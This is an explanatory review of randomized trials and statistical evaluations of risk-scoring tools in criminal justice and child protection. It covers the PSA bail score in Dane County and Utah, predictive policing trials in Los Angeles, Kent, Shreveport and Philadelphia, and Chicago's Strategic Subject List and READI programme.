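**(H − 600) − (H − 620) = 20**

H cancels, so the score led to 20 more cases of needless bail. The sign is the reverse of the one in the table's first row because the total number of harmless people is fixed, so 20 fewer among the released means 20 more among those with bail. Adding the 10 extra missed risks gives 30 more errors per 1,000 cases.

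The number of errors in each group remains unknown. H must be at least 620, because 620 harmless people were released in the group without the score. It can be at most 800, because the group with the score contains 600 harmless people plus at most 200 more. Total errors therefore lie between 220 and 400 with the score and between 190 and 370 without it. Although these ranges overlap heavily, the group with the score has exactly 30 more errors for any possible value of H.

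The two kinds of error need not count equally. If needless bail is *w* times as bad as a missed risk, the change in total harm from errors is

**change in released people with a new arrest − *w* × change in released people without one**

In the example this is 10 + 20*w*, so the score does harm at any weight. In a trial where the two errors moved in opposite directions, whether the score did harm would depend on *w*.

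Imai and colleagues published the first year's counts for 1,891 people, using only each person's first arrest in the study.

| First arrests, first year | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 503 | 494 |
| Released, new arrest | 202 | 211 |
| Cash bail | 243 | 238 |
| Total | 948 | 943 |

With the score, missed risks were 10.7 per 1,000 lower and needless bail 6.7 per 1,000 lower, or about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 in total. But a simple 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from about 90 fewer errors per 1,000 to 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for differences between defendants, also found no statistically significant change. The raw counts are compatible with either a worthwhile improvement or a serious deterioration, although the researchers call their own estimates relatively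 precise.

The method also requires single-blinding, meaning that the printout affects defendants only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the trial's design as guaranteeing this, but Greiner and colleagues' description of the hearings casts doubt on it. Defendants were in the room, and the commissioner usually mentioned the score when he announced his decision, or a court employee often brought it up if he forgot. Supervision could also differ between the groups even when the bond was the same, because the pretrial office used the framework's recommended level in one group and its own judgment in the other. If any of this changed how people behaved after release, H would differ between the groups and would not cancel. The similar rearrest rates suggest that such effects were small, though the effects could also have offset each other.

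### Judging a system that never made a decision

The PSA never decided cases by itself in Dane County, but researchers can calculate what it, or any other program, would have recommended in each case and compare that with the commissioner's decision.

Suppose that in the invented example's 1,000 cases without the score, a new program would have set bail for 150 of the people the commissioner released. The records show that 40 of those 150 were arrested again and 110 were not. The program would have avoided 40 missed risks and added 110 cases of needless bail, a net increase of 70 errors.

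Suppose the program would also have released 40 people for whom the commissioner set bail. It is unknown whether they would have been arrested again. If none would have been, the program would have made 40 fewer errors on them than the commissioner, and if all would have been, 40 more. Where the program and the commissioner agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out. The program would therefore have made between 30 and 110 more errors per 1,000 cases, so the commissioner did better whatever those 40 people would have done.

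The trial's other group can narrow this range. Of the 700 people whom the program would release, the commissioner working alone released 660, of whom 150 had a new arrest and 510 did not. Suppose that with the score he released 670, of whom 155 had a new arrest and 515 did not. Since the two groups are alike, the 700 must include at least 155 people who would have a new arrest if released and at least 515 who would not. That leaves 30 unknown instead of 40, so the range shrinks to between 40 and 100 extra errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that bounds built this way are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

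Applied to the real data, the method clearly showed that strictly following the PSA's recommendations would have produced substantially more needless bail than the commissioner's own decisions. Differences in missed risks were generally not statistically significant. Whether the PSA would have been worse overall depends on how the two errors are weighted. The data favor the commissioner if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk, and are ambiguous below that ratio. They do not favor the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

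The researchers ran the same comparison for Llama 3, an older open-source language model. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked for a yes-or-no recommendation on cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioner, with substantially more needless bail overall and in every subgroup by race and sex, and no general improvement in missed risks. Llama 3 did not receive the police officer's account or the lawyers' statements, so the test provides little evidence about what a language model could do with a fuller file. It does show how researchers can use one trial's data to assess a model that did not exist when the trial ran.

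Both results reflect the PSA's scores combined with Dane County's rule for turning them into recommendations, not the scores alone. A more lenient rule would have led to less needless bail. The researchers also looked for a better way to combine the score with the commissioner's judgment. The best simple rule they found was to show the printout only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. This would have reduced errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

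### One county and one definition of a correct decision

These error estimates use about 40% of the people in the trial, with one year of follow-up. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results. The trial also had few decision-makers, and adding more cases would not change that. Thousands of hearings show precisely how Hanson responded to the PSA, but not how much other officials would differ from him, and judges in Kentucky differed enormously.

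In a later trial in four Utah counties, the PSA made bail decisions more lenient, whereas in Dane County it had left their overall severity almost unchanged. The Utah judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing, and the trial randomly assigned each defendant to have the score either provided or withheld for every arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests. The judges were much harsher than the PSA, while in Dane County the PSA had tended to be harsher than the commissioner. The Utah judges released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they had the score and 18% when they did not. Combining the published figures gives rearrest rates within two years of about 17% with the score and 16% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

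A deeper difficulty is defining a "correct" decision. Wisconsin law allowed commissioners to set a bail amount only to ensure that a defendant returned to court, and in practice they focused on the risk of a missed hearing. In their main results, Ben-Michael and colleagues instead judge decisions by new arrests, although they report similar findings on the PSA's harshness for other outcomes.

Their method also looks only at what a defendant would do if released. Imai, Shin and colleagues argue that a good decision depends on what would happen under bail as well, and they distinguish four kinds of defendant:

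| Kind of defendant | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A risk score gives the same high risk to defendants whom bail would keep from a new arrest and to those who would be arrested again either way. The error count treats bail as correct for both groups. If about 27% of Dane County's defendants would have a new arrest after release, and bail would prevent that arrest for only 5% of all defendants, then bail would not prevent a new arrest for roughly four in five of the people for whom it is counted as correct.

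Imai, Shin and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would weigh the results of each possible decision for a defendant, including the cost of bail. The Utah data suit this approach better than Dane County's because the researchers obtained everything the judges saw, including the arresting officers' written accounts. Even so, to estimate what would have happened under a different decision, the researchers must assume that nothing outside those files influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behavior. They have used this approach to evaluate decisions but have not yet built a triage score for any court.

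## Crime forecasts for police patrols in Los Angeles, Kent, Shreveport and Philadelphia

Unlike bail scores, which rank people the police have already arrested, crime forecasts for patrols usually rank places, so that officers can spend spare time where a burglary or car theft is most likely in the next few hours. Chicago's police also tried forecasts about people. Many departments already did something similar by hand through hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on the few blocks with the most recorded crime. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of such efforts reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. A forecast is therefore worth buying only if it picks better blocks than the maps a department already has.

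Trials of these forecasts also need a different design from the Dane County trial, in which commissioners saw a score in some cases but not others. A patrol car affects everyone on the street, so researchers randomly assigned whole days in Los Angeles and whole police districts in Philadelphia and Shreveport, Louisiana.

### The self-exciting model

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested a model adapted from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries show a similar pattern, which statisticians call self-exciting, because offenders often return to streets close to their last target.

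The program divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block, and calculates a crime rate for each box:

**crimes expected per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ωt)**

Here μ is the box's constant background rate, and *t* is the number of days since each past crime. Each crime temporarily raises the rate, where θ is the average number of further crimes it sets off and ω is how quickly the increase fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary immediately adds 0.02, doubling the rate to 0.04. After a week it falls to about 0.03, and after a month it is almost back to 0.02.

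Early each morning the program re-estimated these quantities from the past 365 days of crime reports and marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each shift. It used only the type, time and place of each crime, and no information about residents.

### A forecasting contest against crime analysts

Mohler and colleagues first compared the model's forecasts with those of police crime analysts. Every day, the model and an analyst each placed 20 boxes per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes inside boxes that no officer had been directed to patrol. The analyst in Kent, England, spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on information about known offenders. The Los Angeles analysts mostly followed maps of the past week's crimes.

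| Area | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 1.7 |
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 2.2 |

The model did better in all three areas, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. More than 90% of crimes fell outside its boxes, but the boxes covered only about 0.1% of the land in Kent and 1.3% in Southwest Division.

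Much of the model's advantage over the analyst seems to have come from the background rate of crime in each place, rather than from detecting new increases. In Southwest Division, 97% of the model's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, while the analyst repeated only 27% of boxes from one day to the next. A map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, but Mohler and colleagues did not report the accuracy of one, although they did for maps based on the past three and seven days.

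The contest was effectively an offline benchmark, although it used live data. The researchers ran only the contest in Kent, so the Kent results provide no evidence about whether patrols guided by the model reduce crime.

### Patrols in Los Angeles

The patrol test ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the model and an analyst produced separate maps, and a random number determined which map officers received for the next 24 hours. The maps differed only in the position of the boxes, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to use their own judgment once there. The trial covered 510 division-days, 249 with the model's map and 261 with an analyst's.

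The main published result is that patrols using the model's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. The researchers derived this figure only from the days with the model's map, by relating the number of crimes in a division to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the two kinds of day. Each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58.

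The random draw decided only which map officers received. How long they spent in the boxes depended on how much free time they had. On a day with many emergency calls, officers have less time for the boxes and there is probably more crime, so patrol time and crime would be related even if patrols had no effect. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions, and the calculation did not adjust for any trend in crime over the same months.

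The relationship between patrol time and lower crime was about twice as strong on days when officers used the model's boxes as on days when they used the analysts' maps, but the difference is well within chance. Per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the published estimates are 0.98 fewer crimes with the model's boxes and 0.47 fewer with the analysts' maps, and the latter is not statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.51 runs from about 1.8 fewer crimes with the model to 0.8 more. The comparison therefore does not rule out busy days as the explanation for the model's result, even if they would distort both results equally.

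The 7.4% is also a comparison between patrolling the model's boxes and patrolling no boxes at all. The researchers used it to project savings of about $17 million a year for Los Angeles, but the same method gives projected savings of about $8 million for the analysts' boxes.

Random assignment supports a simpler comparison, between crime on days when police used the model's map and crime on days when they used the analyst's. Foothill Division had 346 crimes on 62 model days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on model days and 8.9 on analyst days. Southwest Division can't be compared in the same way because its published totals leave out some shifts. Foothill and North Hollywood together had about 2% less crime on model days, with a rough 95% interval from 10% less to 7% more. These counts are compatible with either a useful benefit over the analysts or no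 benefit.

Two of the seven researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, and three more sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the company ties in its acknowledgements. It matters most that developers helped evaluate their own product when researchers have choices to make in the analysis, as they did here.

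### Shreveport and two kinds of failure

Shreveport police built their own forecasts and tested them from June to December 2012, with funding from the US Justice Department. Their model used past crimes, calls about disorder and similar warning signs to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. Three randomly chosen districts received maps of the high-risk squares, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime, so the trial set out to compare the two kinds of map.

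The research organization RAND evaluated the trial and found no statistically significant difference in property crime between districts with and without the forecasts. Compared with the same months of 2011, it fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the forecasts cut crime by about 30% or more.

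Poor implementation may explain the result. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what to do in the high-risk squares, but these meetings never took place. One commander picked a dedicated team to question people about property crime, while another concentrated on drugs and truancy and let officers answer ordinary calls as well. Overtime work fell from 1,144 hours in August to 410 in September and never recovered. Officers were ill, injured or on leave, other overtime was more attractive, and one district had too few air-conditioned cars for the Louisiana summer.

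The theory may also have been wrong. The department produced the forecasts reliably, but the high-risk squares hardly changed from month to month, and officers told RAND's researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were. If both kinds of map mark the same blocks, the forecasts change almost no decisions, and more overtime would not produce a difference between the groups. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), a summary by the Justice Department's research agency, recommends that future trials check how much the two maps differ in where they send officers.

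In the program's first four months, two districts under the same commander had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. The researchers chose that period partly by looking at the data, and much of the fall came in September, when officers' hours had already dropped by nearly two-thirds. The gap between the two groups of districts had also been this large at times before the trial. RAND treats the finding as a reason for another test.

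A researcher who wants to know whether the idea can work needs to know which kind of failure occurred. The distinction matters less to a police chief deciding whether to adopt the program as it stood, since another department would also face sick leave and competing demands for overtime. The chief needs the intention-to-treat result, which in Shreveport was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

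### Four ways of responding in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia trial took the forecasts as given and asked what police should do with them. Ratcliffe and colleagues used HunchLab, a commercial program that combines recent crimes with information such as population density, zoning and the distance to schools. For each district it marked three squares, each 500 feet on a side, for one eight-hour shift a day. The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five:

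- Officers in the *awareness* group heard about the squares at the start of their shift and went there when they could.
- The *marked car* group also had a police car in ordinary markings that patrolled only the squares.
- The *unmarked car* group had a plain car instead, often with officers in plain clothes.
- The *control* group had no access to the program and worked as usual.

The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, violent crime for three months the following winter. Officers could not reach a block without driving through neighboring blocks, so the researchers counted crimes in the squares and the cells touching them.

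| Response | Property crime compared with control | 95% interval | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
| Marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues still present the 31% reduction as modest evidence for marked cars, since a visible patrol is the response most likely to deter a thief. Their reading is plausible, but the reduction is only one of six comparisons, and its interval includes a large increase.

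The percentages are also based on very small counts. Over the three months of summer, the five control districts recorded 489 property crimes during the experimental shifts, but only 68 of them were in the areas the researchers counted. A 31% reduction in those areas would have prevented about 21 crimes, or 4% of all property crime in those shifts. In winter, the corresponding areas had only 24 violent crimes.

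Numbers this low give a trial little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. In *Was the pope to blame?* (2020), Taylor and Ratcliffe simulated four alternative designs. Only one, which used larger patrol areas and so had more crimes to count, had acceptable power. Larger areas would be easier to evaluate, but they would lose the precision that is supposed to distinguish a forecast from an ordinary hot spot map. They would also expose more residents to extra policing.

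The trial probably underestimates how well HunchLab can forecast crime. The researchers required three squares in every district, including quiet ones, and added some randomness because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same block. On about 40% of days, a control district had no property crime during the shift, so there was nothing to predict.

Even a clear success for marked cars would not have shown that the forecasts were useful, because the control districts had neither the program nor a dedicated car. A car assigned to the blocks with the most crime the year before might have done just as well. The researchers had no financial ties to HunchLab's makers, but one researcher was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrols.

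### When patrols change the crime figures

All these trials measured crime recorded by the police, and patrols can change what the police record. Suppose 100 thefts happen in an area and the police record half of them. A new patrol prevents 10 thefts, but because officers are nearby, they now record 60% of the remaining 90. Recorded thefts rise from 50 to 54 although actual thefts fall from 100 to 90, so the patrol appears to have increased theft.

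The risk that extra patrols lead to extra recorded crime varies by offense and by trial design. Victims report many burglaries and car thefts, whereas police record drug offenses mostly when an officer finds them. In Los Angeles, officers patrolled boxes on both treatment and control days, so any extra recording should have affected both about equally. Philadelphia's control districts had no extra car, so extra recording could distort the comparison more there. Ratcliffe and Taylor (2025), in *Policing Predicted Crime Areas*, say the city's database includes activity that officers started themselves as well as crimes and calls that an officer had verified. The researchers counted only serious offenses, which limits the problem but does not remove it. Victim surveys would depend less on where the police go, but few are large enough to cover single blocks.

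Without a control group, changes in how police record crime can easily hide the effect of a forecast. Kent's police bought PredPol's system in 2013, and in the year to March 2018 their recorded crime rose by 34.7%. *Kent PEEL 2018*, a report by the national police inspectorate, HMICFRS, attributes part of the rise to better recording, so those totals can't show the system's effect.

The program also uses recorded crimes to make its next forecast. If officers find more offenses in a box because they are patrolling it, the program raises the box's rate and marks it again, and the new records make the forecast look accurate. Deterrence makes the forecast look less accurate, because a prevented burglary counts as a wrong prediction. In Southwest Division, the model's boxes captured 4.7% of crimes when officers did not have its map and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues interpret the drop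 as a sign that patrols deterred crime, though a difference of eight crimes could be due to chance. To avoid both problems, the comparison with the analysts used boxes that officers had not been sent to.

### Crime that moves

A burglar who sees a patrol car may give up, wait, or walk to the next street. Criminologists call the last two responses displacement. Suppose two neighboring areas would each have 100 burglaries without extra patrols. Patrols in one area reduce its total to 90, but 6 of those 10 burglaries happen next door instead, so the patrols prevent only 4 overall. If the neighboring area is the control group, the measured benefit is 16, the difference between 106 and 90.

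Offenders who don't know exactly where the patrols are may also avoid the surrounding streets. Crime then falls in both areas, and the comparison understates the benefit. RAND notes that earlier research on hot spots more often finds this spread of benefits than displacement. Shreveport's trial districts bordered one another, so either effect could have reached the comparison group.

Mohler and colleagues counted crime across each whole division, so their count includes burglaries that move a few streets away. Delayed burglaries are a bigger problem for their design, because a burglary put off until the next day may fall on a day with the other map. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues checked the eight hours after each shift. Property crime was about 40% less likely then in the marked-car districts than in the control districts, the opposite of what displacement would produce, but this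 result was not statistically significant either. Ratcliffe and colleagues also cite interviews in which researchers described two passing police cars to more than 130 offenders. Of these, 63% said they would choose a different place or come back later, and 23% said they would commit no crime that day. These answers are weak evidence of what offenders do, but they suggest that counting crimes only inside the patrolled squares would be a mistake.

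### What became of the forecasts

Kent's police adopted PredPol's system across the county after a four-month trial in one area, during which street violence fell by 6%. The system cost £100,000 a year, according to KentOnline. The force dropped it in March 2018, after five years. In BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, a superintendent said it was "challenging" to show whether the system had helped reduce crime.

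PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 US police agencies over nearly three years. HunchLab's makers sold it in 2018 to the gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter, which renamed it. After the sale, Ratcliffe and colleagues could no longer obtain the log files that recorded which variables had mattered in the Philadelphia forecasts.

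SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, sells a patrol tool called ResourceRouter. According to the company's *ResourceRouter Proactive Patrol*, the tool issues daily forecasts of where to patrol and leaves out minor offenses that are more open to "enforcement bias". The company reports that the number of ResourceRouter customers more than doubled in 2024. Buyers may not think of the tool as predictive policing, a term that is often avoided even for tools that fit the usual definition, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024).

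The College of Policing, which sets standards for police forces in England and Wales, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, some of them for predictive policing. Its chief executive has promised "rigorous evaluation", according to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

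## Predicting who will be involved in shootings in Chicago

Two programs in Chicago acted on forecasts about people instead of places. In 2013 the police gave district commanders a list of residents whom a model ranked as likely homicide victims. In 2017 a group of nonprofits began offering paid work and therapy to men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. They found half of these men with a model that also used police records. Both models identified people in unusual danger, but the police and the nonprofits used the names very differently.

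### The police department's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind the police's Strategic Subject List. The first version used only two facts about a person. It counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many victims had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. The counts covered five years and gave recent arrests more weight. The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district, plus everyone with the maximum score. Headquarters staff then changed some names by hand, and the list went out in March 2013 with 426 people.

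For *Predictions put into practice* (2016), RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and found that commanders got almost no instructions on using the list. Headquarters had suggested using existing anti-gang programs where possible and otherwise left the response to each district. Seven districts assigned officers to contact listed people, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and five did some of both. More than two-thirds of commanders' presentations to their superiors did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, although the model had picked them as possible victims.

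### More arrests but no detectable gain in safety

The police were unwilling to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group afterwards. Hand-picking had left some people with high scores off the list, and district quotas had put people with lower scores on it in quieter areas. Both helped the researchers find unlisted people with scores similar to those of listed people. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, criminal record and score. Listed people still had higher scores on average (269 against 209). The researchers adjusted for that gap, but they could not adjust for whatever headquarters staff knew when they added or removed a name.

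Over the next year, listed people were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. The 95% confidence interval for shootings runs from about 63% lower odds to 75% higher, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list, so even complete protection for everyone listed would have prevented only three more deaths.

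After the list came out, homicides across the city fell by about four per month. To check whether the list was responsible, the researchers reran the analysis with false start dates. They found a similar fall when they used October 2012 as the start date and a larger one when they used February 2013, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

The only clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This result is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group. Its *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if the list had no effect, was just over 0.01. The researchers tested five outcomes, and the simplest correction for that multiplies the p-value by five, to about 0.07.

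If the difference is real, it could mean that listed people committed more shootings, that the police solved more of the shootings they committed, or that the police arrested more listed people who were innocent. Saunders and colleagues favor the second explanation. The police told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. Arrests are a poor outcome measure for a tool that changes whom the police suspect. The dates of the shootings might have helped to show which explanation was right, since the list could not have led to a shooting that came before it, but the records gave dates for only five of the nine.

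The department kept expanding the program without finding out whether it worked. By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police were using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people, including anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offense. A gunshot victim with no arrest record had no score. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, even though the scores appeared in arrest reports and sometimes reached prosecutors. One commander guessed that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16% were confirmed members in the department's own data. The police shut the program down in November 2019, after receiving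 $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

### A lottery for scarce places

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) offered men 18 months of paid work, up to about 30 hours a week, combined with cognitive behavioral therapy. In the therapy, groups practiced noticing the thoughts that turn an argument into a fight. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized controlled trial of the program with 2,456 men from five of Chicago's most violent neighborhoods.

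An algorithm identified 1,232 of the men by using arrest and victimization records to estimate each person's chance of involvement in a violent gun crime, as a victim or an arrestee, over the next 18 months. Outreach workers, who knew the neighborhoods and often the men themselves, referred 878. The remaining 346 came from jail, prison or parole. The researchers did not share the scores or the men's names with the police.

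According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), READI had too few places for everyone eligible, so a lottery decided who received an offer. If a neighborhood had 20 places for the algorithm's candidates, the researchers took the 40 eligible men with the highest scores and drew 20 at random. Outreach organizations likewise supplied two names for every place. The men who lost the draw formed the control group and could use any other services they found.

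When places are scarce, someone has to go without whether or not there is a study. A lottery gives every candidate the same chance and prevents staff from favoring people they like. It can also give a man ranked 35th a place over a man ranked 5th. That would be hard to defend if READI were known to work best for the men at highest risk, but nobody knew whether it worked at all. Some outreach workers still felt that the men they had referred were in life-or-death situations, and tried to find other help for those who lost the draw, which would make READI look less effective than it was.

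A lottery also makes a trial cheap, because the program serves as many people as it would have anyway and provides no services to the control group. Bhatt and colleagues took their outcomes from existing police records, so they didn't have to survey men who moved often and distrusted institutions. The records are incomplete. They leave out crimes outside Chicago, and only 5% of nonfatal shootings in the city led to an arrest in 2016. The figures for victims are much more complete, because hospitals must report gunshot wounds to the police.

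The police could have tested their list in the same way. Each district was to receive about 20 names, and the department could have picked them at random from the top 40. Commanders would have had just as many people to contact, and comparing the people picked with those not picked would not have required guessing why headquarters left someone off.

### No clear effect on the primary outcome

READI reached men in extreme danger. Over 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Of the men offered the program, 55% started it.

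The primary outcome was an index that weighted three counts from police records equally. An offer lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 lower to 0.02 higher and a p-value of 0.26. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a review by one of the study's funders, calls the trial well conducted and its effect on the index negligible.

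The three counts did not all move in the same direction.

| Per 100 men, over 20 months | Control group | Effect of an offer | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting and homicide victimizations | 11.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Shooting and homicide arrests | 2.7 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 5.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The middle column of effects is the intention-to-treat result. The last column is roughly that result divided by the 55% of men who started, which assumes that an offer had no effect on those who never did. The most quoted finding, a 65% fall in shooting and homicide arrests, comes from the last column and represents 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants than the 3.4 expected. Among all men who received an offer, the fall was about 45%. The control group had only about 33 of these arrests, and the group that received offers had about 15 fewer.

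On its own, the fall in arrests has a p-value of 0.045. But a program with no effect would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 in three independent tests. After Bhatt and colleagues adjusted for the three tests, the p-value rose to 0.13. They had originally planned to combine the two kinds of arrest into one count, but separated them after seeing how high the men's risk of gun violence was. The combined count fell by only about 0.9 per 100 men offered a place, from 8.1. The separate result for shootings is therefore promising, but weaker evidence than a result specified in the original plan.

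In a pre-planned analysis, Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. By this measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or about 4 to 18 times its cost (p = 0.03). At least 70% of the savings come from crimes attributed to participants through their arrests, and the calculation gives great weight to the same small number of shooting and homicide arrests. It therefore does not independently confirm that those arrests fell because of READI, even though it looks like much stronger evidence than the index. It does show how much a real fall would be worth, which is a good reason to run a second trial.

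### Outreach workers and the algorithm

The results differed by referral route. Among men referred by outreach workers, taking part reduced shooting and homicide arrests by 79% (adjusted p = 0.03) and victimizations by 43% (adjusted p = 0.08). The researchers had planned to compare the routes, and the primary index differed between them by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).

| | Algorithm | Outreach workers | Jail, prison or parole |
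|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of gun violence | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Control group's actual involvement | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Started the program if offered a place | 37% | 78% | 60% |
| Change in victimizations per 100 offers | +2.3 | −4.4 | −2.1 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to +6.2 | −8.6 to −0.2 | −9.1 to +4.8 |

The trial does not show that outreach workers choose better than an algorithm, because the routes differed in more than the choice of men. Offers were randomized separately within each route, so the effect of an offer is a fair estimate for each group, but the route a man came by was not randomized. Outreach workers had usually talked to their own candidates about READI before the random draw. For the algorithm's candidates, they started with little more than a name, an age, a photograph and some arrest locations, and they often had to win the trust of a stranger. Through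 2018, outreach workers could not find 14% of these men.

The better results could therefore come from the workers' choice of men, from their existing relationships or from both. A city adopting the whole program might reasonably start with outreach referrals, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest. To find out whether the algorithm or outreach workers choose better, researchers would have to randomly assign each place to one or the other, and then recruit all the men in the same way. The result for the algorithm's referrals is also imprecise, and its interval includes a modest reduction in victimizations.

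### High risk did not reliably mean high benefit

READI is an unusually direct test of whether the people at highest risk gain the most from help. The algorithm ranked men only by risk, and it did find men at very high risk, but the trial detected no benefit among them. Men referred by outreach workers had similar actual risk and appeared to gain a great deal. They were also in more danger than their risk scores indicated, probably because the outreach workers knew about disputes and friendships that were not in police records.

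Predicted risk still seemed to matter within the outreach group, where the decline in violence came almost entirely from men whose risk scores were in the top half for the whole study. But three-quarters of the outreach workers' candidates were in the bottom half or had no score, so the workers were not reliably picking the men who would gain most either. The algorithm's candidates with equally high scores showed no similar decline. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work better together, though they call this analysis exploratory because the groups were small. Across all three routes, the difference in effect between higher-risk and lower-risk men could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

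Differences in attendance do not readily explain the pattern. Among men referred the same way, those with high and low scores started the program at similar rates, and outreach participants did not consistently work more hours than algorithm participants with similar scores. If men with lower scores gain little, a city should use the scores to narrow the outreach workers' lists. If a participant's relationship with his outreach worker made the difference, the city should keep the algorithm's candidates and spend more on getting to know them.

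## Risk scores for child protection referrals in Pennsylvania and Colorado

Child protection agencies in the United States also receive more reports than they can follow up, but families have little choice about being visited. Each year the agencies respond to about four million calls alleging abuse or neglect, involving roughly a tenth of the country's children. Staff decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate and which to close without a visit. Grimon and Mills (2025) explain in *Better Together?* that a mistake either way can do harm. A child whom nobody visits may suffer further abuse or die, while an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family.

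Some counties now show staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. In Colorado, the score reflects the predicted chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relies mostly on the household's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation. Staff therefore have to combine the score with what the caller said, because a child with no history can have a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A long history can also produce a high score when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

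### Before and after the score in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated score for child protection decisions. Call screeners use it for reports that mainly concern neglect, because state law requires an investigation of every report that meets its definition of abuse. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but staff can override it. In roughly the first two years after full introduction, staff followed the default in only 61% of cases.

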